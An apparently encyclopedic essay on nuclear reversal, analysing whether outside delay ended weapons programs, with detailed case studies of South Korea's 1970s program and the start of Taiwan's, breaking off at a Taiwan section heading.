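# Nuclear reversal: when delaying a weapons program led to its end

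## What nuclear reversal is, and what it means to delay a weapons program

Nuclear reversal is a state's decision to stop pursuing nuclear weapons, before or after it has built one. Several governments have made that decision since 1945, often after years of technical trouble at home and obstruction from abroad. Scholars disagree about how much the obstruction contributed. Slowing a weapons program may give the state's leaders, or their successors, time to drop it, or it may only postpone the first bomb.

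Interest in the question goes back to a forecast that the American president, John F. Kennedy, made at a news conference on 21 March 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons. Asked whether he still hoped for a treaty banning nuclear tests, he replied that unless the talks succeeded there might be ten nuclear states by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975, and that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had nuclear weapons (Kennedy, *The President's News Conference*, 1963). Kennedy was giving totals, but later accounts often turn the last figure into twenty-five new nuclear states, as Jennifer Knox and Sharon Squassoni do in their introduction to Squassoni's collection *The Next Fifty Years of Nuclear Proliferation* (2021). Knox and Squassoni also cite a lower US Defense Department estimate from February 1963 of eight new nuclear powers, which would have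 made twelve in all.

Even the lower estimate was too high. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, according to the *Overview of the Nuclear Disarmament Resource Collection* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built a small arsenal and destroyed it.

How surprising this is depends on how one counts the states that might have joined them. *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?* (Bleek 2017) counts thirty-one that at least explored the possibility of a weapons program, seventeen that launched one, and ten that acquired deliverable weapons. Another summary of Bleek's paper gives sixteen launches, so the line between exploring and launching is not sharp. Writers often don't distinguish the two. *The Altered Nuclear Order in the Wake of the Russia-Ukraine War* (Gibbons,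 Herzog and colleagues 2023) describes the same thirty-odd states as having "initiated" programs in one place and "explored" them in another.

The number of cases to explain depends on how reversal is defined. Twenty-one of Bleek's thirty-one states never acquired a weapon, but fourteen of those never launched a program, so there was nothing to delay. Only seven launched a program and never got a bomb, so more than half of the states that launched one succeeded. The cases in which delay could have prevented a weapon are therefore few, and statistics alone will not show whether it did.

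Kennedy's warning was also conditional, and governments acted on warnings like his, so the small number of nuclear states today does not show that he misjudged the danger. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* makes a related point about civil nuclear power. Officials had feared since the start of the nuclear age that reactors would spread the bomb, and the policies they adopted in response may have helped prevent this.

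### The stages of a program and the two material routes

A nuclear weapons program has four broad parts. Leaders decide to start one, or at least allow scientists to explore one. The program must then obtain fissile material, turn it into a working weapon, and fit the weapon to an aircraft or a missile. These parts can overlap. It is often unclear whether leaders have decided to build a bomb, because a government can fund work that would be useful for one without having made that decision.

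Fissile material is the ingredient of a nuclear weapon that states find hardest to obtain. They can produce it by enriching uranium to a high level or by separating plutonium from spent reactor fuel.

Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to about 5 percent, as Mark Hibbs explains in an essay in Squassoni's collection. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 93 percent, according to a glossary from the Washington Institute, a think tank that studies the Middle East. Because the same technology can produce both, a government can build an enrichment plant and say, truthfully or not, that it wants reactor fuel.

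While a reactor runs, some of the uranium in its fuel turns into plutonium, which a reprocessing plant then separates chemically from the used fuel. A state that takes this route needs both a reactor and a reprocessing plant. Here too, it can point to a civil use, because several countries have tried to recycle plutonium as fuel.

Exporting governments learned about both routes at about the same time. Hibbs recounts that India set off a nuclear explosive in 1974 with the help of a reactor from Canada and heavy water from the United States, both supplied under agreements that allowed only peaceful use. In the same period, a scientist serving Pakistan's program stole enrichment know-how from a civil project in the Netherlands. Until then, Hibbs writes, even technologically advanced countries had not fully grasped how much harm peaceful nuclear goods could do.

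Outsiders can also cause delay most easily at the stage of producing fissile material. Enrichment and reprocessing plants are large, take years to build, and need specialised equipment that few firms make, so a refused export licence can hold up the whole program. Work on the weapon itself needs less space and fewer foreign purchases, which makes it harder for outsiders to detect and to stop. Inspectors can also track fissile material by weighing it and keeping accounts of it.

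Analysts measure a program's progress by its "breakout time", which the Washington Institute glossary defines as the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one device. The measure is useful, but it leaves out the work that remains after the material exists and does not estimate whether leaders will give the order to build a weapon. The political scientist Scott Sagan has complained that political scientists often neglect the technical facts that determine how fast a state could get the bomb, while technical writers neglect the politics that determine whether its government is able to develop one.

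### How a program comes to be late

Delaying a weapons program means making it take longer without removing the aim of building a weapon. The most direct means are supply-side controls, which use export restrictions and pressure on suppliers to deny a program equipment, materials or knowledge. A program that cannot buy a component has to make it at home, look for a smuggler or change its route to fissile material, all of which take time. The drawback is that engineers who learn to make the component themselves no longer depend on an export licence.

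Denying a country nuclear technology works only if other sellers also refuse. When one supplier won't sell a reactor or a reprocessing plant, other firms and governments that sell them have a commercial reason to step in. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, treats the spread of nuclear weapons as largely the outcome of dealings among suppliers, buyers and "thwarters", powers that try to stop the trade. She argues that competition among suppliers helps the buyer, that the United States and the Soviet Union did much to suppress this competition, and that the conditions for suppressing it may be eroding.

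Threats to cut off aid or end an alliance affect leaders' decisions rather than the nuclear plants directly. Many states that considered the bomb had or wanted a security guarantee, a stronger state's commitment to defend a weaker one. The guarantor can offer more protection if the weaker state stops work on a bomb and threaten to withdraw protection if the work continues. Gibbons and colleagues describe American "strategies of inhibition" in use since the 1960s, which include sanctions, treaties, diplomacy and coercion as well as alliances. Threatening to withdraw protection can backfire, though, because a government that believes it will lose its protector has more reason to want a bomb.

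Exposure by intelligence services causes little delay by itself, but it makes other measures possible, since allies must know about a plant before they can object to it. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* argues that a civil nuclear program makes a parallel weapons effort easier to detect and makes sanctions more costly to the state. If so, reactors that seem to give a state a head start on a weapon also give outsiders something to monitor and threaten. Some governments have gone further and used force. Doreen Horschig, a contributor to the volume by Gibbons and colleagues, lists military strikes, cyberattacks, assassinations and sabotage among the methods.

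Mismanagement also delays weapons programs. Building a bomb is a large industrial project, and governments that run such projects badly will run this one badly too. Gibbons and Herzog cite Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's case studies of Iraq and Libya, where weak state capacity slowed the work, and Alexander Montgomery's finding that states often failed to build a weapon even with sensitive foreign help. When a program with poor managers and hostile suppliers falls ten years behind, an outside observer has to guess how much of the delay each caused.

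### The treaty, the inspectors and the exporters

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), signed in 1968 and in force since 1970, is one of three institutions that provide the legal and commercial framework for these efforts. As NTI explains, it allows five states that had already tested nuclear weapons to keep them for the time being, but requires them to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise not to receive, make or acquire nuclear weapons and to open their peaceful nuclear facilities to inspection, but they keep the right to civil nuclear technology. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea left in 2003.

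The early years of the NPT suggest that it gets too much credit for halting the spread of the bomb. Knox and Squassoni report that most observers give it the pivotal role, but only 57 states had joined by the end of 1970, compared with 191 by the time they wrote. An essay on the history website Bunk names Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa among those that stayed out while they had active weapons programs. The essay likens the young treaty to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". The treaty lacked effective verification and had an initial term of 25 years, and its members did not extend it indefinitely until 1995. Other states could not appeal to the treaty when dealing with a state that had refused to sign it, so they had to rely on trade and political pressure.

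The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments set up in the late 1950s, runs safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Hibbs notes that the agency has never concluded that a state diverted plutonium for a nuclear explosive from a power reactor under its safeguards. That is a good record for the places inspectors visit, but it is less reassuring about places they do not know of. Knox and Squassoni count the secret programs in Iraq and Iran among the treaty's failures, though they credit the agency with better methods since then for finding undeclared work.

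The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a group of exporting governments that agree on guidelines for what they will sell and on what conditions. It took shape between 1974 and 1976, after the Indian test. Each member applies the guidelines, which are not a treaty, through its own export licences. They are meant to address the competition that Gheorghe describes. If the main sellers ask for the same conditions, a buyer gains little by going from one to the next.

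### Reversal, hedging and the argument for buying time

In his winter 2002–03 article *Never Say Never Again*, Ariel Levite set out to explain why the "nightmare proliferation scenarios" of the 1960s had not come true. He had been a visiting fellow at Stanford University and became a senior official of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission in 2002. He found a surprisingly large number of documented reversals. He argued that scholars had paid too little attention to reversal and restraint and were not aware enough of the biases and limits in their data.

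His main addition to the vocabulary was nuclear hedging, a strategy between pursuing a weapon and giving one up. A hedging government deliberately keeps the ability to build a bomb fairly quickly without deciding to build one. That ability is called nuclear latency. *Exploring Nuclear Latency* (Pilat, 2014) defines it as having many or all of the technologies, facilities, materials and skills that a weapon requires, but not a full operational weapon. A country can have latency simply because it has a large civil nuclear industry, so showing that it is hedging requires evidence that somebody chose that policy.

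Hedging complicates any list of reversals. A government that stops work on a weapon but keeps its enrichment plant may have given up the bomb or only postponed the choice, and for some years outsiders can't tell which. Definitions of reversal are also loose. CISAC's *Nuclear Reversal Revisited Again* (2004), a notice for a seminar that Levite gave at Stanford, describes his subject as decisions to "slow or stop" weapons programs. Slowing and stopping are better kept apart, since the open question is whether slowing a program leads to stopping it. Prevention is the stronger outcome, in which the program ends before a first weapon is built and nobody resumes it. Rollback is reversal after weapons already exist, as in South Africa, so it comes too late for prevention.

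Levite gave the United States most of the credit for nuclear reversal. In his view, American policy created a political climate that encouraged governments to forgo nuclear weapons or restrain programs they already had. Because this claim concerns a general climate more than any one threat or embargo, it is plausible but hard to test. The United States was also a leading promoter of the NPT, so those who credit the treaty and those who credit American policy may be pointing to much the same events. Gibbons and Herzog list other possible causes, including norms against the bomb and the difficulty of managing a program. Levite also warned that some states might abandon their restraint.

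Levite concluded that buying time is the key component of a nonproliferation strategy. If many governments are hedging, they have not yet decided whether to build a bomb, and each year without one is another year in which they may decide against it.

Levite (2019) later made an argument that weakens his own thesis. In *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, he contends that nuclear activity that looked military often had other motives, and that intelligence estimates, and many academic studies since, were too alarmist in attributing an intention to get the bomb to states that had little or none. To the extent that this is right, American policy deserves less credit, because some of the states it supposedly restrained were never going to build a weapon. He still maintains that weapons programs take a long time to mature, which gives outsiders a chance to learn what drives a program and to influence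 how it ends.

A chapter from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Abating Demand* argues that states stay non-nuclear when they conclude that they are better off without the bomb, and that this conclusion is harder to bring about once a program exists. Removing the threat or ambition that started the program is no longer enough, because the program itself changes the institutions and politics around it. On this view, time can work against reversal, because laboratories grow and gain defenders in the government during the delay.

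### Two tests for a case of delay

Delay mattered in a particular country if it left time for a political change that ended the program, and if the program would not have failed or ended without the delay.

Both come down to a comparison of dates. Let $B$ be the year in which the program would have produced its first weapon if no outsider had obstructed it, with all its own mistakes included. Let $D$ be the number of years that outside obstruction added, and $P$ the year in which a political change ended the program: a new leader, say, or a bargain with an ally, or the disappearance of an enemy. Delay made the difference between a bomb and no bomb only if

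$$B < P < B + D.$$

Suppose a program would have taken ten years without export controls, and the controls added eight. If the government decides to give up the program in year fourteen, the delay prevented a bomb that the country would otherwise have had for four years by then. If it decides in year seven, the program would have ended without a weapon even without the controls. If it decides only in year twenty, it will already have built the bomb in year eighteen, and the controls will only have postponed it.

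The formula treats $P$ as independent of the obstruction, but obstruction often affects it. An embargo makes a program more expensive, and the expense may persuade a leader to stop. A threat to end an alliance may bring the decision to stop forward by years. In such cases the outsiders helped bring about the decision as well as delaying the program, so the result should not be credited to the passage of time. Obstruction can also push $P$ back if it convinces a government that it is surrounded by enemies and should finish the program.

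No one can observe $B$ either. Historians estimate it from the state of the plants when work stopped, from documents, and from later accounts by scientists and officials, who often had an interest in making the program look more advanced or more innocent than it was. If a government never intended to build a weapon, there is no such year. Levite advised in 2019 that studies of reversal depend on good primary evidence and need considerable care. Because the programs were secret, that evidence is better for some countries than for others.

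## South Korea: a program suspended under American pressure

South Korea is one of the better documented cases, although nearly all the documents are American. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976* (Burr, 2017) collects declassified cables and memoranda that show the American side almost month by month. Burr warns that Korean records of how President Park Chung-hee reached his decisions may not exist, since it is unclear what became of Park's papers after his assassination in 1979. Historians depend heavily on a CIA study, finished in June 1978 and released in 2005, for what happened inside the program. *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* (Hayes and Moon, 2011) quotes the study at length and adds its own account of why the program stopped.

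### Why Park wanted a nuclear option

Park, a general who had ruled since the early 1960s, already had a security guarantee. At the end of the 1960s the United States kept 63,000 troops and tactical nuclear weapons in South Korea, but Park worried that the troops would leave.

In January 1968 North Korean commandos came within a kilometre of the Blue House, President Park's residence, on a mission to kill him. Days later North Korea seized an American intelligence ship, the *Pueblo*, and in April 1969 it shot down an American reconnaissance plane. The United States did not retaliate for any of these attacks, and it warned Park not to retaliate either. In July 1969 President Richard Nixon announced what became the Nixon Doctrine. The United States would still shield its allies against nuclear powers, but an ally facing any other kind of attack would be mainly responsible for its own defence.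 According to *The Failed Plan* (Han 2023), Nixon had withdrawn an infantry division by the end of 1971, which cut the American force to 43,000. He had also begun talks with China without consulting Park. Seoul, which held about a third of the country's people, was only 30 miles from the border.

Histories of the program often add the fall of Saigon to this list, but it came in April 1975, some months after Park had authorized work on a weapon, so it can't explain why he started. It may explain why his ministers were so stubborn later that year. Burr suggests only that it increased Park's resolve.

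The starting date is less certain. Han relies on the recollections of Park's officials, most of them published decades later. O Won-chol, who oversaw defence industry at the Blue House, said Park told him in 1972 that the country needed nuclear weapons to keep the peace. Another official recalled a 1972 plan to start work on basic nuclear technology in 1973 and have a source of high-purity plutonium by the early 1980s. The CIA dated Park's authorization of weapon design to December 1974, but it also reported that a single physicist, helped by an explosives technician, had been working on a design since 1972. The accounts are compatible if Park spent two years exploring the idea before he funded a real program.

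It is also unclear what Park authorized. American officials reported in November 1974 that he had told Korean journalists he had ordered scientists to build atomic bombs by 1977. CIA analysts concluded in 1978 that he had decided only to acquire the capacity to build them, as a precaution, which would mean the program began as hedging.

### Project 890

The program, code-named Project 890, was based at the Agency for Defense Development (ADD), a military research agency. It had separate teams for missiles, nuclear warheads and chemical warheads. By mid-1975, the nuclear team had about fifty scientists and technicians, some recruited from abroad, working on warhead design, high explosives and computer codes. CIA analysts wrote that the team "suffered from internal squabbling and technical incompetence and apparently made little progress" (quoted in Hayes and Moon).

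The missile team was five times as large, with more than 250 people by mid-1976. It was redesigning the Nike Hercules, an American anti-aircraft missile, to hit ground targets up to 350 kilometres away. It had successfully fired small test motors but had not built a prototype when the project stopped.

Much of the program's trouble came from Park himself. He made the decision alone after a vague briefing and would not delegate supervision within the Blue House. Nobody wrote a study of the arguments for and against having nuclear weapons, or worked out who would control them. The ADD exaggerated its abilities to win a larger budget. CIA analysts described South Korea's research agencies in this period as "operating essentially as unguided rockets".

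Estimates of how far the program was from a bomb varied widely. Park spoke of 1977. The American report of November 1974 put the earliest date at 1980, assuming that South Korea would break its safeguards agreements. The CIA's *South Korean Capabilities for Nuclear Weapons Development* (1975), a longer interagency study from January 1975 that was released in redacted form only in October 2024, judged that South Korea would need at least ten years to produce a device. When the State Department passed this estimate on to its embassy in Seoul, as Burr reports, it wrote that South Korea could have nuclear weapons and missiles "within 10 years", which turned the study's minimum into a maximum.

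The January study treated technology as the main obstacle, even with some foreign help. Money was a smaller problem, since a program to make one or two weapons a year would cost about $200 million over a decade, and the defence budget for 1975 alone was about $1 billion. South Korea's two research reactors could not make enough plutonium for weapons, and the analysts thought that inspectors would soon notice if anyone diverted fuel from its American power reactors. The analysts also considered a scheme in which Korean engineers would learn from a Canadian power reactor and then build an uninspected copy, which would start up in 1987.

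### Closing the routes to plutonium

Park's planners hoped to save time by buying a reactor and a reprocessing plant, which they could not build themselves. In the early 1970s several countries were competing to sell both, and American officials had to deal with each supplier separately.

In January 1972 the South Korean government asked two American companies and a Japanese one about reprocessing technology, but American opposition soon ended the talks. In May the government turned to France. *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (Choi and Lee, 2024) traces what followed through Korean and American archives. The French atomic energy commission, which also wanted to sell reprocessing technology to Pakistan, signed a memorandum with South Korea in October 1974. A contract with the French firm Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles followed in April 1975. In September the board of the International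 Atomic Energy Agency approved safeguards for the plant, so the sale was legal and the plant would have been open to inspection.

Korean officials therefore argued that the United States had no grounds to object. They called the plant a laboratory for training and study, and pointed out that Japan was buying a much larger one from France. American officials replied that they did not doubt the inspections but did not want any plutonium plant on the Korean peninsula. *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, a July 1975 White House staff memorandum by Lodal and Elliott, predicted that everyone would take such a plant as proof of a weapons program and that North Korea would press its allies for the same capability.

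In October 1975, the South Korean ambassador, Hahm Pyong-choon, said that the plant was too small to matter. Deputy Secretary of State Robert Ingersoll answered that it could separate 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of continuous operation. That was enough for about three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki. According to Burr, Hahm conceded that the point was "devastating" and added that his government might have to cancel the plant if the Americans insisted.

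The second target was a Canadian research reactor, the NRX, which South Korea had been negotiating to buy. It was similar to the one India used for its 1974 test, and after that test Canada broke off the talks at American request. Canada was still willing to sell a CANDU power reactor, which runs on natural uranium, but required South Korea to first ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it did in the spring of 1975. Canadian negotiators also insisted on a say over any reprocessing of the CANDU's fuel. Meanwhile, American officials got South Korea to accept an American veto over reprocessing fuel from American reactors. After this, even if the French plant had been finished, South Korea could have lawfully reprocessed almost no fuel there without a supplier's permission.

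South Korean officials also negotiated with Belgium for a small plant to make reactor fuel from mixed plutonium and uranium. CIA analysts wrote that it would have given the country "the last key" to the final stages of the fuel cycle. Hayes and Moon put its capacity at one weapon's worth of plutonium a year. The United States and Canada used their financing of South Korea's power plants to make the country drop this project too.

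Reactor loans gave the United States its strongest economic leverage. South Korea imported its oil and planned to replace much of it with nuclear power, which it could not afford without foreign credit. American officials warned that Congress would block an Export-Import Bank loan for Kori-2, the country's second American power reactor, if the French sale went ahead. A memorandum held by the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, put the cost of cancelling the sale at "conceivably a few million dollars" and described American and Canadian credits as "massively dwarfing" it.

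Even so, the South Korean government held out for months. On 8 September 1975 and again on 24 October, its acting foreign minister refused to cancel the plant. In November senior State Department officials told the secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, that they saw an "element of bluff" in these refusals and advised more pressure. They kept a moratorium on the plant in reserve, which would let Park back down without losing face and give the United States time to discuss South Korea's energy needs. On 2 December Kissinger approved stronger opposition.

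By then the French government was also having doubts. As early as June 1975, a French official had told the Americans that reprocessing sales made little money and that France would not object to a cancellation if somebody compensated the firm. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing wanted American help with missiles and computers for France's own nuclear force. He would have preferred South Korea to cancel, because supporters of an independent French nuclear policy in his government and the atomic energy commission wanted the sale, so he delayed his approval. In mid-December, a Korean official who met the firm's representative in Japan learned that Giscard himself was holding up the project.

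South Korea gave way in January 1976. It signed an agreement assuring Canada that it was not pursuing the reprocessing plant, and the CANDU reactor sale went ahead the next day, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea’s First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023). Kissinger agreed with his Canadian counterpart that their governments had delivered a "knockout blow", according to History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*.

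It set back the plutonium supply, but Project 890 continued for another eleven months. In the meantime, its missile engineers had shown how a buyer could get around a single supplier. When American officials opposed the ADD's purchase of a propellant plant from Lockheed in California, the ADD bought the technology from a French company. The United States then had to negotiate over the missile itself, and the ADD agreed to limit the missile's range to 180 kilometres. But the other sellers of reprocessing technology had come to accept the American position, and Korean engineers could not easily build a reprocessing plant themselves.

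### Why Park gave way

Park suspended Project 890 in December 1976. According to Hayes and Moon, American officials had by then told his ministers and Blue House staff directly that the program threatened the alliance. CIA analysts gave two further reasons. They wrote that Park's willingness to stop was "strongly conditioned by the poor performance of the ADD", and that he had no immediate need for nuclear weapons.

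Hayes and Moon put the most weight on displays of American commitment. In August 1975 the US defense secretary, James Schlesinger, met Park, and they agreed that the two countries' forces could stop a North Korean attack without nuclear weapons. American generals also introduced a new war plan that called for a quick counteroffensive into the North. On 18 August 1976, North Korean soldiers killed two American soldiers in a fight over a poplar tree that blocked the view at Panmunjom, in the border zone. The United States sent warships to the coast and flew B-52 bombers on daily practice runs while soldiers cut the tree down. Hayes and Moon argue that this show of force went beyond what Park had expected.

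The dates count against reassurance as the cause of the January decision. Schlesinger saw Park on 27 August 1975, and in the next two months Park's government twice refused to cancel the French plant. The response at Panmunjom came seven months after the cancellation, so it can help explain only why Park suspended the rest of the project. Han goes further and objects that scholars who credit American security promises have shown only that the promises and the reversal happened at about the same time. He argues that an offer of cooperation on civil nuclear energy persuaded the South Korean government.

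Choi and Lee give a third explanation, that South Korea abandoned the plant when it became clear that France would not deliver it. The timing fits this well, since the news from the French firm came only weeks before the cancellation. But Kissinger decided to press harder in the same month, so the timing does not show whether the French news or American pressure led to the cancellation. Giscard's hesitation was also partly a result of American diplomacy.

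Supplier pressure best explains the January cancellation, since South Korea risked losing reactors it needed for the sake of a plant that France might never build. The cancellation left the warhead group with no prospect of plutonium, and by December the group had little to show for its work. Park could give up a failing project and keep the alliance. The program's weakness probably made American pressure more effective, because the same threats might have met more resistance if the ADD had been close to a working design.

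Some scholars doubt that Park was still trying to get a weapon by late 1975. Choi and Lee summarise work, including Choi's own, that describes the program as a bargaining chip. On this reading, Park had already accepted that he would have to stop and was delaying to win better terms. Choi and Lee add that he used French backing to get as much as he could from the United States. He gained two meetings in 1976, at which American and Korean officials discussed further nuclear assistance, but they did not go on to revise the agreement that restricted reprocessing.

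The politics inside Park's government are uncertain too. CIA analysts believed that an informal group of opponents had formed in late 1975, including O Won-chol, the economic planners, the electric company and the foreign ministry, and that the danger to the alliance was their best argument. Some historians, however, describe O as one of the program's protectors. If the analysts were right, the Carnegie chapter's claim that a program gains defenders as it grows is incomplete, because this one also gained opponents as the harm to the rest of the government became clear.

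### Carter's withdrawal plan and the return to missiles

In the summer of 1975, Lodal and Elliott warned that stopping the French sale would leave South Korea's basic reasons for wanting a weapon in place. President Jimmy Carter strengthened those reasons in 1977. On 26 January, within a week of taking office, he ordered a plan for removing American nuclear weapons from South Korea. He also intended to withdraw the remaining American infantry division.

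South Korean politicians and newspapers began to discuss a national bomb in public in May 1977. CIA analysts thought this was meant to reassure the public and put pressure on Carter, and found no sign of a real debate inside the government about acquiring weapons. In August they predicted that a complete withdrawal of American nuclear weapons would make Park more determined to rely on himself. In September the missile engineers were allowed to resume work on extending the range of the Nike Hercules. They began test flights in April 1978, partly to persuade Park to approve a missile with a range of 300 to 500 kilometres by about 1985.

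The nuclear work did not resume in the same way. In June 1978 CIA analysts reported no evidence that South Korea was designing a weapon, seeking enrichment or reprocessing technology, or stockpiling fissile material. The ADD had moved its weapon designers to general work on high explosives. The analysts knew that this skill would be useful if a nuclear program started again, and that many planners thought the country might eventually need one. They also noted that South Korea had bought laser systems that suggested it was starting a small program to separate isotopes, a form of enrichment. This seems to conflict with their finding on enrichment, but they may have distinguished between trying out a technique in a laboratory and trying to acquire a plant.

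The analysts judged overall that Park's government tolerated such research because it kept the option open without committing anyone to building a bomb. This is close to Levite's definition of hedging. The 1976 suspension had therefore turned an active, if weak, weapons program back into an option, and the analysts thought that South Korean confidence in the United States would most influence any later decision to take up that option.

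That confidence recovered somewhat before Park died. The two countries set up a combined military command in 1978, which made it almost certain that American forces would fight in any new war. Carter withdrew about 1,500 soldiers in two steps and then abandoned the plan in 1979. Park seems to have remained interested in long-range missiles. In August 1979 Congressman Anthony Beilenson complained to the State Department that South Korea had obtained drawings and equipment from the Atlas Centaur, an American rocket with a range of about 8,000 kilometres.

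### Did the change of leader end the program?

Park was murdered on 26 October 1979. The CIA had treated his nuclear program as dormant in a 1978 study, but a rumour spread widely in South Korea that the agency had arranged his death to stop the bomb. General Chun Doo-hwan, who seized power in 1980, badly needed American recognition. In 1981 he shrank the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, took the word "atomic" out of its English name, and scrapped what was left of the nuclear weapons and missile programs. Hayes and Moon see this as part of what he gave in exchange for the Reagan administration's support.

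If the reversal dates from Chun's decision, as some would argue, delay may have mattered a good deal. Under the most pessimistic American estimate, South Korea would have had a bomb by 1980, so in the notation of the two tests $B$ would be 1980 and $P$ would be 1980 or 1981. The years lost after 1975 could then have kept Park from getting a weapon before he died.

The evidence for an earlier end is stronger. Park had given up the French plant almost four years before his death and suspended the weapon design nearly three years before it. When he had a strong reason to restart both in 1977, he restarted only the missiles. Chun made the reversal harder to undo by removing people and research that could have supported a later program, but he did not stop an active bomb program. If $P$ is placed at the end of 1976, the political decision came before every date that American estimates gave for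 the first weapon. The program would then have ended without a bomb even if nobody had slowed it, provided Park had made the same decision. He almost certainly would not have made it without the pressure, so foreign obstruction mattered here mainly because it brought the decision forward.

A completed American withdrawal might have changed this. Nobody knows what Park would have done if Carter had carried out his plan, but he could have built on the high-explosives work and the lasers. When the United States removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991–92, the country did not resume a weapons program, but American troops stayed that time and South Korea's conventional forces were much stronger.

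### Laboratory work and latency since 1980

Some sensitive research continued after Chun's cuts. In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had carried out nuclear experiments without declaring them to inspectors. A comment published with Burr's collection lists the main ones, citing a 2005 article by Jungmin Kang and colleagues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Scientists enriched uranium by a chemical method from 1979 to 1981, separated small amounts of plutonium in the early 1980s, and experimented with enrichment again in 2000.

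The dates make it hard to argue that Chun ended this work. The first experiments began around the end of Park's rule and continued into Chun's, the plutonium work took place while Chun was seeking American approval, and the last enrichment experiment came under an elected government. The amounts of plutonium were small, and the experiments do not show that any president after Park wanted a bomb. They are better evidence that scientists stayed interested in the technology after their leaders had given up its military purpose. Kim Chul, who had led the reprocessing project in the 1970s, still kept its blueprints on a shelf in his study when a reporter visited him for Time's *Radioactive Slips*, and he said, "We should own that technology."

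South Korea now needs such experiments less, because its civil nuclear industry has given it far more latency than it had under Park. In 1975 American analysts thought a device would take at least ten years. In 2017 Burr cited South Korean sources who thought a testable device would take six to nine months. One newspaper estimate he lists put the whole effort at a year and a half, including six months to produce the fissile material. These optimistic figures come from a public debate and assume a government ready to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accept the consequences. Even if the true time is several times longer, South Korea is much closer to a weapon now than it was during Park's program.

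South Korea still lacks the plants that the United States denied it in the 1970s. The two governments renewed their nuclear agreement in 2015 and relaxed some of the old restrictions. Choi and Lee write that the new terms allow, in principle, the reprocessing of used fuel and the enrichment of uranium up to 20 percent, but not nuclear weapons. The governments have therefore reopened, for civil purposes, a question they disputed in 1975.

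Public opinion has moved further toward nuclear weapons than official policy has. Han cites a 2021 survey in which 60.1 percent of South Koreans favoured developing them. Geopolitical Monitor's *The Secret History of South Korea’s Nuclear Weapons Program*, written while Donald Trump was campaigning to return to the presidency, puts support at 60 to 70 percent and finds no indication that the government was considering a program. It attributes the support to North Korea's arsenal and the fear that Trump would withdraw American troops. Fear of an American withdrawal also moved Park after 1969. These polls probably overstate demand, since people can say yes without weighing sanctions or the loss of reactor fuel, the consequences that changed Park's mind.

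The government has so far dealt with that fear through the alliance. In 2023 South Korea agreed not to develop nuclear weapons in exchange for the deployment of American submarines that carry them, according to the reference article *South Korea and weapons of mass destruction*.

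## Taiwan: a promise in 1976 and a forced shutdown in 1988

Taiwan promised the United States in September 1976 to give up reprocessing, three months before South Korea suspended its program. But Taiwanese scientists kept working towards a weapon until a much harsher American intervention stopped them in 1988.

The Nationalists, who governed Taiwan as the Republic of China, had lost the mainland to the communists in 1949. Their leader, Chiang Kai-shek, ruled as an autocrat, and the United States had promised by treaty to defend the island. When China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964, American officials found Chiang badly shaken, according to *Taiwan's Nuclear History*, an essay in Thinking Taiwan by Mike Weber, a former State Department employee. Chiang told them that a single attack could wipe out Taiwan, and he doubted that American weapons would deter one.

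### Wu Ta-you's advice against the 1967 plan

In June 1966 the U.S. Embassy in Taipei reported that Chiang had ordered the Defense Ministry to develop a nuclear weapon. The embassy's informant, the historian Hsu Cho-yun, said Chiang had overruled the vice minister of defense, General T'ang Chun-po, who thought the project was beyond the country's means. The United States had refused to sell nuclear materials, and talks with Israel had broken off. Almost no Chinese scientists abroad would take a job on the project, even at $1,200 a month, because they feared the government would never let them leave Taiwan again and knew that secret work would keep them from publishing.

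By 1967 the ministry had a larger plan, the Hsin Chu Program, to buy a heavy-water reactor, a heavy-water plant and a plutonium separation plant, all from the West German company Siemens for about $120 million. Chiang's government sent the proposal for review to Wu Ta-you, a physicist who had just arrived from the United States to head a science advisory committee. Wu found that some colleagues opposed the plan but kept quiet because they did not know what Chiang thought. He later published his report to Chiang, with an account of what followed, in *A Footnote to the History of Our Country’s “Nuclear Energy” Policies* (Wu 1988).

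Wu expected the cost to pass $140 or $150 million, when the country's foreign exchange reserves were a few dozen million. The plan also needed thousands of scientists and engineers. The ministry proposed to train them by sending about 100 students a year abroad for two or three years. Wu replied that this would teach people to run a plant somebody else had built, and that designing an aircraft is different from flying one. He also warned that a plutonium plant under the Defense Ministry would make other countries suspect a weapons program, and that Taiwan had no uranium of its own. He advised Chiang to buy only the reactor, accept international safeguards, put a civilian committee in charge and leave the other two plants for later.

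On 12 August 1967 the secretary general of the National Security Council told Wu that Chiang had accepted every suggestion. The 1967 report dealt mainly with money, people and foreign suspicion. Wu's published account also argues against a bomb on strategic grounds: Taiwan was too small to survive a nuclear attack and hit back, and owning a few weapons might tempt China to strike first. He added that passage in 1988, so it is not evidence of what persuaded Chiang.

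Wu stopped a purchase that the United States was ready to let through, although one of his reasons was fear of a quarrel with Washington. Burr (1999), in *New Archival Evidence on Taiwanese "Nuclear Intentions", 1966-1976*, found that the State Department had told its embassies in March 1967 not to block the Siemens sale, provided that West Germany insisted on safeguards.

Wu's success was limited. The Defense Ministry's scientists called him a traitor, and he wrote in 1988 that his only regret was that his advice had not affected later events. He judged himself too harshly, since Taiwan did not buy all three plants at once. But he had approved the reactor, and the military then looked for the other parts separately.

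### A reactor without a reprocessing plant

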